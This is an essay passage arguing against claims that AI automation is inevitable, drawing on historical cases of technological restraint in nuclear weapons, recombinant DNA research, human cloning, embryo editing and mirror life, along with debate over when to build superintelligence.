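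- **Contribution to the Industrial Revolution.** Maas takes this one most seriously, but historians still disagree about whether coal, population, printing or a culture of improvement was decisive, so they can't say which earlier inventions mattered.

Maas would count all these societies as evidence and weigh each case on its merits. That seems right, though they may turn out to carry little weight. Maas quotes the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, who argued that technical change before capitalism was more contingent because no "economic force field" guided it. Firms that share one world market and read the same papers are under pressures that the Maya never felt. But anyone who discounts Mesoamerica for that reason must also discount it as evidence of convergence, and it is the Mechanize founders' best example.

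### Whether, when and in what form

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed an older and more careful version of the argument, the "technological completion conjecture". The conjecture is that, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". If they neglect one route to a capability, general progress will eventually make that route or another so easy that it takes only a tiny effort.

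Bostrom says the conjecture could be false if some possible technology were too difficult however long people worked on it, or if people could develop one but never did. He gives no dates, accepts that research funding can bring some capabilities forward, and does not claim that people will use a capability once they have it. What happens to humanity may still depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on laws and on individual choices.

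The Mechanize essay does not distinguish between three claims that Bostrom separates. The best supported is that AI able to do almost any job will exist eventually. *Progression of the Inevitable*, an earlier essay on the same theme, concedes that nobody can prove this without re-running history. But even Clancy, who argues in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* that small accidents have large and lasting effects on technology, expects the major paradigms to appear one way or another. He thinks policy can change only their timing, sequence and details.

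Nobody, including the founders, defends the claim that the timing is fixed. The founders leave open the choice between hastening the revolution and waiting for others to start it, and they recommend hastening it. Drago finds it odd to recruit people for something inevitable, and compares the founders to Marx, who wrote a pamphlet urging on a revolution that he thought was a law of history. This objection is weak, because one can consistently work to hasten something that would have happened anyway. A stronger objection is that if a few engineers can hasten full automation, other people can presumably delay it.

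The third claim, that AI's form and use are fixed, rests on the example of the robots and the rooms. The example explains why somebody would sell the robots, but it does not settle who owns them, which jobs the law reserves for people, or who gets the money. Those questions matter to Barnett too. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett put the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Mechanize answers that redistribution, investments and charity would support people, but that makes their welfare depend on political choices that technology does not determine.

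Drago also believes that people can steer the technology itself. Solar and wind power once could not compete with coal, but government subsidies increased production and lowered costs until they could. He wants investors to give similar support to AI that helps people instead of replacing them, such as models trained to serve a single user, cheap systems that small groups can run themselves, and powerful tools for narrow scientific problems. More customers would mean faster learning and lower costs. Drago has a stake in this, since his company, Workshop Labs, is building single-user models. Part of his case was that AI agents were still unreliable in 2025, which is less convincing now. He also accepts that the opportunity may close, because people who have lost their jobs cannot pay for tools.

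His energy example weakens the essay's argument more than he claims. The founders say that restraint is easy when a good substitute exists. Renewable energy shows that governments can deliberately create a substitute, so they have some control over whether a technology is irreplaceable.

Keller, a more sympathetic critic, accepts in *Water Above the Ocean* the determinist view that the way people produce things shapes their societies. Rice, for example, needs irrigation that a whole community organises, while wheat suits family farms. Keller therefore worries about AI, because a government that no longer needs its citizens' labour has less reason to treat them well. But against the comparison to a stream in a valley, Keller points out that some lakes and glaciers lie miles above the sea, that some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years, and that the Amish likewise still exist.

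The Amish are a less comforting example than they seem, because they live in a country whose army uses the latest technology. Keller's comparison of former British colonies is better. According to Keller, Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia left it slowly and peacefully, while in India hundreds of thousands of people died and millions lost their homes. Countries can reach the same outcome by very different routes, and the route can affect how many people die.

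### Whether humanity can get better at choosing

All the essay's examples of failed restraint come from societies that coordinated poorly. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that the founders treat this weakness as permanent. He grants that humanity is not a very coordinated agent at present, but says that how agency works at large scales could change, and he thinks the long-run trend is towards more large-scale agency. A civilisation that could form intentions and carry them out could navigate the tech tree. This is close to the idea of a "choice transition".

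The obvious objection is that such a change might take centuries, while AI is advancing on a scale of years. Kulveit describes the situation as a race between people building tools for coordination and people making human labour worthless. His point is a strong argument against the claim that no choice could ever matter, but it doesn't show whether people will learn to coordinate in time. How much time they have depends on how far anyone can slow AI down.

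### What a delay is worth

The claim that a technology was "only delayed" is hard to test. A ban that has lasted thirty years may still collapse, so the founders can describe any successful restraint as a delay that hasn't ended yet. Drago makes a related complaint that the founders can decide whether a technology had a "decisive advantage" after seeing whether people built it. Predictions made in advance are better evidence. Karpf, in *The myth of technological inevitability*, describes a March 1998 magazine cover that showed a fictional girl, born in 1999, who introduced herself as a clone.

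Even if every restraint eventually fails, one could still hold for a person's whole lifetime. Suppose a ban has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing in each decade. It has a 73 per cent chance of lasting thirty years and a 35 per cent chance of lasting a century, but only about a 0.5 per cent chance of lasting five hundred years. A determinist would be right that the ban will almost certainly fail, but several generations could live under it before it does.

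A fairer test would look for technologies that somebody had a large incentive to pursue but didn't. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which need further study. One of the cases in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, with a value of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of this century. It may be weaker evidence against the founders than that figure suggests. AI Impacts' *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* warns that it isn't clear who could capture the value in such cases, so the real temptation might be nearer $10 billion than $1 trillion. The incentive to automate is more direct, because a firm that automates its payroll keeps the savings, while the benefits of a cooler planet are spread across everyone. Like the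 lists of simultaneous inventions, lists of these cases are also flawed because they don't give a rate.

They can still suggest what makes restraint work. Anders Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* compares many bans and finds that they tend to succeed when the technology needs large, costly and visible equipment, when few people want it, and when one authority decides. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before anyone had used them on a battlefield. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, and when many parties are involved. None of the bans he examined was fully effective. Frontier AI has some features of each group. Training it takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, but a great many people want the result, several governments have a say, and anyone who obtains a finished model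 can copy it like any other file. The founders' comparison with encryption therefore applies to copying a finished model but not to training one.

Delay can be valuable because it changes the order in which things arrive. Sandberg imagines a world in which people developed vaccines before they crossed oceans, and the peoples of the Americas escaped the epidemics that followed Columbus. No technological dependency ruled out that order. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, reasons similarly about AI. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers accept that superintelligence is coming and propose delaying it until 2040 so that the world is ready.

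Delay can also do harm. Keller mentions the children who will die waiting for cures and the lives that self-driving cars could save. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, because everyone now alive will die without some radical advance in medicine. Counting only the interests of existing people, he finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

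About 0.75 per cent of the world's people die each year. Suppose that superintelligence would either save everyone alive at its launch or kill them all, and that the risk of it killing them is 20 per cent today. An immediate launch would then give each person an 80 per cent chance of being saved. If the launch were delayed by a year, 99.25 per cent of them would live to see it, so the chance of success would have to rise above 80.6 per cent for the delay to be worth it. On this rough calculation, people alive today gain from waiting a year if safety researchers can cut the risk by more than a little over half a percentage point in that time, and lose if progress has stalled.

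In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom finds that under many of the assumptions he tests, the best plan is to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He says the paper leaves out the case for reducing extinction risk for its own sake. Someone who cares about all future generations would accept a much longer wait for a much smaller gain in safety. Either way, the date is worth arguing about.

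### Two exceptions

The easiest way to test the founders' theory is to look at the exceptions they allow. If they are right, people give up a technology for a long time only when something else does the job nearly as well or when the benefits are a long way off. Their example of the first exception is nuclear power, and their example of the second is human cloning.

Sandberg's reading of cloning supports the founders, since he thinks the bans have held simply because hardly anyone wants it. But low demand can itself result from social norms, which AI Impacts found can create strong disincentives to pursue a technology, especially when enforceable rules back them up. If few people want to clone a child because they think it would be wrong, the restraint works by keeping demand low, and the founders have mistaken a moral choice for a missing incentive.

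Neither exception covers nuclear weapons, which have no close substitute and give their owner an immediate military advantage. The founders call such technologies the "true test" of human control, and point out that many countries built the bomb. A country that could have built one and had enemies to fear, but still decided against it, would be evidence for human control.

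## Nuclear weapons: deliberate choices by rival states

Nine countries have the atomic bomb. If Barnett and his co-founders are right that nobody can hold back a weapon with no substitute, far more countries should have it by now.

### A secret decision

By the start of the Second World War, physicists around the world knew that an atomic bomb was possible in theory. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that Britain began the first serious programme and that the United States, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union soon followed. In late 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt authorised the American effort, which became the Manhattan Project. It was so secret that most members of Congress voted for its funds without knowing what they were for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after Roosevelt's death made him president in April 1945.

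The United States built the bomb mainly because it feared that Germany would build one first. In *The Franck Report*, a secret memorandum by seven scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote that Germany "certainly had no scruples" about using such a weapon. In fact, the German programme never got far.

Allied intelligence officers found evidence of this in captured German papers in late 1944. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, left the project around then because his reason for joining no longer applied, but almost no one else left. The Chicago scientists, who knew less about the captured papers, continued to fear a German bomb until the war in Europe ended. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the Americans tested their first bomb in July, and in August they destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

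By then the project had other purposes. Officials hoped the bomb would end the war with Japan, and some expected it to give them leverage over the Soviet Union. The Franck Report also addressed the argument that taxpayers would want a return on their money. There is little sign that anyone in charge asked whether the work should stop once Germany was out of the race.

### The alternative the scientists proposed

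The Interim Committee, a group of officials and scientists who advised Truman on the bomb, favoured using it against Japan without warning. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, discussions behind the memorandum began after the physicist Arthur Compton briefed the Chicago staff on the committee's findings on 2 June 1945. James Franck and his six colleagues finished the memorandum nine days later.

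The scientists argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly. Scientists elsewhere already knew the basic physics, and the Soviet Union was bound to have uranium somewhere in its vast territory. They also argued that a bigger arsenal would not bring safety, because a rival who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

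The memorandum proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It argued that both optimists and pessimists about an international agreement should oppose an early surprise attack on Japan. If an agreement was possible, the attack would destroy the trust it depended on. If no agreement was possible, an arms race would start as soon as the world saw that the bomb worked, so the United States should keep it hidden and use the time to extend its lead. The scientists admitted that the case for secrecy had a weak point, since the public might not pay for further work without a demonstration, and leaks might start the race anyway.

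They also pointed out that the United States had large stocks of poison gas but had not used them, and that Americans opposed using gas even to shorten the war in the Pacific.

The memorandum did not change the plan. A panel of senior physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised that it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. An army censor inked out a sentence of the memorandum and changed its description of the bomb from "a million" to "a thousand" times more destructive than a rocket bomb.

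### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 governments did take up the question on behalf of the whole world. The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission with twelve members, and on 14 June the American delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, told it that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead". His speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), set out these terms:

- An international authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, and would license and inspect all other nuclear work.
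- The authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control.
- Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and none of the five great powers could use its veto in the Security Council to prevent it.
- The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system was working.

The first of these terms made cheating easier to detect. If only the authority could run uranium plants, finding a national plant would be enough to establish a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what the plant was for.

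Much of this came from an earlier plan by a group of American experts that included Oppenheimer. They wanted to spread the authority's plants across many countries, so that no single state would hold them all if the system collapsed. Baruch kept that idea but added the punishments and the ban on vetoes, and returned much of the mining and refining to private companies.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons first and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. At the time only the United States had any. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

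The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned Baruch's plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, partly agreed. He compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Americans wanted to see both of the Soviet Union's cards, its secrets about its research and its uranium deposits, before deciding whether to keep playing.

Baruch and the Soviets fought hardest over the veto, though it may have been the least important issue between them. Wallace argued that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to act against it anyway, even by going to war. Neither side gave way. On 30 December the commission adopted Baruch's report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *1946*, covered the session for the New York Herald Tribune and described Gromyko objecting, in English,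 to the loss of the veto. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and it went no further.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. One obstacle, common to most arms control, was that inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them what to bomb in the Soviet Union. Stalin was also unwilling to let foreign inspectors move freely around the country.

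Neither government much wanted an agreement, either. Many American officials thought their monopoly would last for years. People in Washington joked that the Russians could not deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945. In correspondence in November 1946, he approved "special inspection bodies" under the Security Council. The historian David Holloway, who discusses the correspondence in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, does not take this as evidence that Stalin thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

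The arms race went much as the Chicago scientists had feared. After the Soviet test, Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, although his scientific advisers had recommended against it, partly on moral grounds. The world had fewer than 20 nuclear weapons in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

### Why there are nine nuclear states

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy told reporters that by the 1970s a president might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. Four countries had the bomb at the time, and nine have it today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kennedy was describing a danger rather than making a forecast, and he had reason to choose alarming numbers because he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests. Even so, nuclear weapons have spread far more slowly than he feared, although the technology has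 become much easier to master.

*Paths Untaken* (Maas, Verfassungsblog, 2022) gives a fuller count. States undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. If nine have lasted, states gave up 71 to 76 per cent.

Maas thinks that people underestimate how often states hold back from building a weapon, because cancelled weapons are less visible than existing ones and sometimes leave no records. He mentions Edward Teller's idea for a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and the radiological "death dust" that three countries studied and then abandoned. People who hear of such cases tend to assume that the weapon would never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. Maas accepts that these assumptions must sometimes be right, but they also make any successful restraint look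 like a technical failure.

The count of bomb programmes is also biased in the other direction. A government that asked a committee to look into the bomb and then lost interest gave up much less than one that had built a reactor for it. Counting both as abandoned programmes overstates their restraint. The most informative cases are the states that had the means to build a bomb and a reason to continue.

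The bomb became less attractive to many of those states, partly by design. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which the United States and the Soviet Union drafted together despite the Cold War, has been in force since 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five states that tested a bomb before 1967 promise to pursue disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). Forgoing the bomb was less risky for a state whose neighbours had also joined.

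The United States also promised to defend its allies, with its own nuclear weapons if necessary. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, the main exporting countries agreed to restrict sales of sensitive equipment and materials.

An example shows how these measures work together. Suppose a country would gain 5 points of safety from its own bomb, and the cost of building it is equivalent to 2 points. Without an ally, the country gains 3 points overall by building. If an ally offers protection worth 4 points on the condition that the country doesn't build, the country does better to accept. If it starts to doubt the ally and values the promise at only 2 points, building becomes the better choice again. But if export controls have meanwhile raised the cost of a bomb to 4 points, building gains the country only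 1 point, so it still does better to rely on the ally.

### Conscience or pressure

Self-interest could explain all of this. The strongest powers may have kept their own bombs and made it against other states' interests to build them. Alternatively, many governments and their voters may have come to regard the bomb as wrong, or as too dangerous for anyone to have, and put that belief into law through the treaty. Three countries that stopped provide some evidence for each explanation.

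In 1971 the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from South Korea, and President Park Chung-hee started a secret nuclear weapons programme. He arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. American officials warned him that he was risking the alliance and the financing of his civilian reactors. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and cancelled the French plant the following year.

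South Africa went further than any other country that gave up the bomb, building six before President F. W. de Klerk had them taken apart around 1990. Principle may have played some part in the decision, but the bombs had also lost most of their use. Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, and the Cold War was ending. The government also wanted to escape its isolation, and critics suspect that it did not want to leave the bombs to a government elected by the black majority.

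Sweden is the best evidence that moral objections can help keep a state from building nuclear weapons. In the 1950s its military leaders wanted the bomb. The country had uranium, reactors and excellent engineers, it belonged to no alliance, and the Soviet Union lay across the Baltic. If competition alone decided such matters, Sweden would probably have built the bomb. But the governing Social Democrats were divided, and the party's women's organisation campaigned against it on moral grounds. The government allowed research but kept postponing a decision while public support declined, and Sweden signed the NPT in 1968.

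Even in Sweden, the motives for forgoing a bomb were mixed. Building one would have taken money from the air force and navy, and many Swedish officials expected American help if war came. Tytti Erasto, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), told DW that Swedish nuclear policy has changed drastically since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and Sweden joined NATO. Such a large shift in response to a changed threat suggests that conscience alone did not guide the policy.

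In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas finds that real moral or political scruples motivated restraint in only a few cases, though he thinks states have held back more often than their rational interests would predict. The second claim is hard to check, because historians can usually find an interest to fit whatever a state did. Interest probably explains most of the record. South Korea is unlikely to have stopped when it did without American pressure, and the expense of nuclear weapons helped the moral campaign against them in Sweden.

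Even if states went without the bomb out of self-interest, governments had deliberately shaped that interest. Governments, two of them bitter rivals, created the alliances, inspections and export rules that made the bomb unattractive, and they did so to change other states' incentives.

### Arms control in 2026

States have done much better at limiting the number of nuclear powers than at getting rid of the weapons. The world's arsenals peaked at around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. By January 2026 the total had fallen to 12,187, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). It fell because Russia and the United States dismantled old warheads faster than they deployed new ones. SIPRI expects the total to start rising again. China's arsenal has grown to about 620 warheads, and France has ordered an increase in its own.

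New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep respecting its main limits while the two sides negotiated, but President Donald Trump turned him down, according to Daryl Kimball's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026). The American government wants an agreement that includes China. China refuses, arguing that the countries with the largest arsenals should disarm first, and so continues a dispute over the order of disarmament that dates from the Soviet era.

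On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for 80 minutes. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals. Kimball points out that the same three countries, with Britain and France, made a stronger statement in 2022, which named a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal.

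The NPT is under strain as well. In May its members failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row. The immediate cause was a dispute between the United States and Iran. The United States wanted the text to state that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, while Iran wanted it to condemn American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites that were under international inspection. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) also describes the five recognised nuclear powers working together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft.

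### Building, spreading and limiting

The five-question test gives a different result for each part of this history.

| | Building the first bomb | Spreading to nine states | Limiting the weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alternative open?** | Yes | For each state, but doubtful for the world | Yes |
| **Question taken up for those affected?** | By a few officials, for one country | No | Yes, in treaty negotiations |
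| **Reasons about the overall outcome?** | Mainly about winning the war | No | Yes, mixed with self-interest |
| **Did events follow?** | Yes | There was no decision to follow | Largely on spread, only partly on disarmament |
| **Did it hold?** | Hardly tested | Does not apply | Mostly on spread, while the last limits on arsenals have lapsed |

A very small group deliberately chose to build the first bomb. Whether that was a collective choice depends on how far an elected president can decide in secret for his country, and nobody in the project had any right to decide for the rest of the world. The fifth question hardly applies, because a state can decide to build a bomb without needing anyone else to hold back.

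Each later nuclear power also made a decision, usually with a particular rival in mind. The Soviet Union was responding to the United States, India began working towards a bomb after China's test in 1964, and Pakistan was responding to India. No one decided that there should be nine nuclear states, and several of the nine would have preferred to be the last. The total resulted from each state's own incentives, even though every state acted deliberately.

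The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty comes closer to a civilisational decision than anything else in this history. Nearly every state has joined it, and it has held for more than half a century although many members could have gained by breaking it. But India, Pakistan and Israel, which together have about a fifth of the world's people, never signed. Any member may also leave on three months' notice if it decides that its supreme interests are in danger. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

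## Gene technology: research moratoria and bans on altering humans

Most states that gave up nuclear weapons did so because other states gave them incentives to. People who think a group can also hold back on principle often point to the molecular biologists who, in 1974, stopped some of their own most promising experiments, although no law required it and nobody had yet been harmed.

### The pause of 1974

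Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. By 1973 they could splice a frog gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry, and let the bacteria copy it. They mostly used *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Some biologists feared that a strain carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer.

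In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, asked colleagues throughout the world to defer two types of experiment (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*). One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into a form that bacteria could copy. The scientists also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider guidelines. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that colleagues might have to abandon worthwhile work. Two of the signatories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had helped to invent the recombinant DNA technique.

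According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the recombinant DNA moratorium was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and everyone observed it.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead, with precautions to match the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution. These ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind airlocks and showering on the way out.

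Their other safeguard was to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. If one bacterium in a million escaped, and one escapee in 100 million survived, only one in 100 trillion would do both. The scientists still deferred some experiments, including any with DNA from highly dangerous microbes. They wanted to start with strict standards and revise them as they learned more.

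The NIH turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. Researchers had to work at one of four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and use weakened bacteria for the riskier experiments. The NIH prohibited a few kinds of experiment. It could enforce the rules only by withholding grants, so they did not bind private companies.

Some researchers were tempted to bypass the rules. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's paper for an American report on human cloning, examines several disputed cases. In one, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and started again with an approved plasmid. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients in Israel and Italy with recombinant DNA without his university's approval,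 and lost federal grants as a result.

The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions. Researchers had found that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* did not readily settle in the gut. To test the original fear, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found the DNA far less infectious than the virus.

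### Who was in the room

Almost everyone with a say at Asilomar was a molecular biologist. Laboratory cleaners and people who lived near the laboratories had no representatives. The organisers also excluded germ warfare and the genetic alteration of humans, so the meeting discussed how to do the experiments safely and not what they might lead to. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium.

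Critics such as the historian Susan Wright argue that the narrow agenda helped scientists keep control of their own field. Many participants at Asilomar wanted to keep legislators out, and lawyers there alarmed them by explaining who would be liable for an accident. In 1977 Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA. Scientists lobbied hard against them, and none passed.

The criticism of the procedure is fair, but the criticism of the motive is only partly convincing. A wish to avoid legislation may explain why Berg and his colleagues settled the matter so quickly in 1975. It doesn't explain why they called for the pause in the first place, because Congress had shown little interest in recombinant DNA at that point.

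### Cambridge takes a vote

Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. When the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, heard about it, he called a public hearing for 23 June 1976. The NIH happened to release its guidelines the same day. Residents packed the city hall, and according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, high-school students opened the evening with "This Land is Your Land".

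Two weeks later the council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. It also asked for an advisory board. Some people wanted a board of supporters and opponents with a few neutral members, but the Cambridge City Manager (1976) rejected the idea because he thought it would breed antagonism. He instead appointed eight residents, including a nurse, a nun, a structural engineer and an infectious disease doctor, to consider whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. The board resembled the citizens' assemblies that some people now propose for AI.

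The board reported in January 1977 that the research could proceed under the NIH rules with extra safeguards. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* says that Vellucci asked for another 90 days of moratorium and got 30. In February the council turned the board's proposals into law. Vellucci's amendment to ban all the work failed, and The Harvard Crimson's *DNA is here to stay* notes that he then voted for the ordinance, making the decision unanimous.

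The citizens reached conclusions close to the scientists', but their review gave the power to refuse to people with no stake in the research. The ordinance also covered all such research in the city, whoever funded it. Cambridge Day credits the debate with leading to the biotechnology boom in the city's Kendall Square. Clear rules may well have reassured companies, though having Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology nearby must have helped too.

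### Copying people

Asilomar's organisers had put off the question of altering humans. It returned in February 1997, when Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within days President Bill Clinton barred federal money for cloning people and asked private laboratories to refrain too. Dozens of countries later banned human cloning, although the United States never passed a federal law against it.

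In 2001 France and Germany proposed a binding treaty to ban cloning babies. Hardly anyone objected to that ban, but the treaty failed because governments disagreed about cloning embryos for research. The United States and several Catholic countries wanted to ban that too, while Britain and others permitted it. After more than three years of argument, the UN General Assembly settled in March 2005 for a non-binding declaration that called on states to prohibit all human cloning. It passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

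The restraint has held anyway. A sect announced a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced evidence, and nobody has made a credible claim since. Safety is part of the reason. Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts, and the Chinese scientists who cloned monkeys in 2018 transferred 79 embryos to get two healthy animals.

### Editing embryos

Gene editing is a harder case than cloning because more people see a use for it. CRISPR, which researchers adapted for gene editing in 2012, cuts DNA at a chosen point so they can change the sequence there. If they edit a one-cell embryo, the child may pass the change on to later generations.

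In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him within days. USC's *Build-A-Baby* describes how he and two collaborators forged ethics documents. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. In 2019 a group that included Emmanuelle Charpentier, one of CRISPR's inventors, called for a global moratorium of several years on the practice. Other leading scientists preferred to work out standards for its eventual use, and no formal moratorium followed.

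Most countries with relevant policies already prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis and her colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of 96 did so, five of them with exceptions, and that no country expressly allowed it. In the United States, the ban is a passage of about 100 words that Congress has attached to its spending bills every year for a decade. It stops the medicines regulator from considering any proposal to implant an edited embryo. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that the Broad Institute, which licenses two of the newer editing methods, also forbids its licensees to use them for heritable changes.

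Since 2025 several companies have set out to change this. Preventive raised $30 million, the largest known investment in the field, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *A third start-up joins the race to create ethically-acceptable CRISPR babies* (2025). The entrepreneur Cathy Tie co-founded Manhattan Genomics, closed it after a dispute with her co-founder, and started Origin Genomics in March 2026. The headline of her Guardian interview with Kleeman (2026) gives her view as "There is no way to stop this".

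There are several possible ways round the American ban. Congress could drop the 100 words, which Manhattan Genomics wanted it to revise. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports disapprovingly that Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which let some patients have unapproved treatments. A company could also go abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive was considering the United Arab Emirates, but in NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies* the company denies that it is working towards a baby and says it does only preclinical research.

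Academic research has moved closer too. In 2026 a team at Columbia University used a gentler version of CRISPR on one-cell human embryos, with support from a company that screens embryos for parents. The team did not implant the embryos, and no American law forbids such research when it is privately funded. But Alexis Komor, a pioneer of the method, thought the team may have broken a "gentleman's agreement", according to Tangermann (2026) in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*.

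Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, reported for NPR that as of late September, making an edited baby was still illegal in the United States and Origin Genomics was testing its technology on cells. A basic technical problem also remains, because editing often changes only some of an embryo's cells. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells to check, so it cannot be sure about the rest.

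### Mirror life

All these debates began after somebody had the technology or nearly had it. Scientists are trying to decide about mirror life much earlier. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one form of each. DNA, for example, is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule. Immune defences might fail to bind to it because its molecules would be the wrong shape, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might not infect it.

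In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that mirror bacteria could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants, and should not be made unless compelling evidence showed they were safe. Mirror bacteria could not digest most ordinary food, but the scientists argued that they could live on nutrients that have no handedness. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, some of the 38 had worked towards creating mirror life before deciding against it.

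Glickstein and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that mirror life could be created in ten to 30 years. Nobody is currently known to be trying to create it, though the EU, the United States and China have all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019 (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Several American funders have since said they will not pay for it. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers have warned that it could pose a "catastrophic threat to humanity". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct with voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, and an international working group is drafting policy recommendations. Much agreement has formed in two years, but so far it has produced more promises and advice than law.

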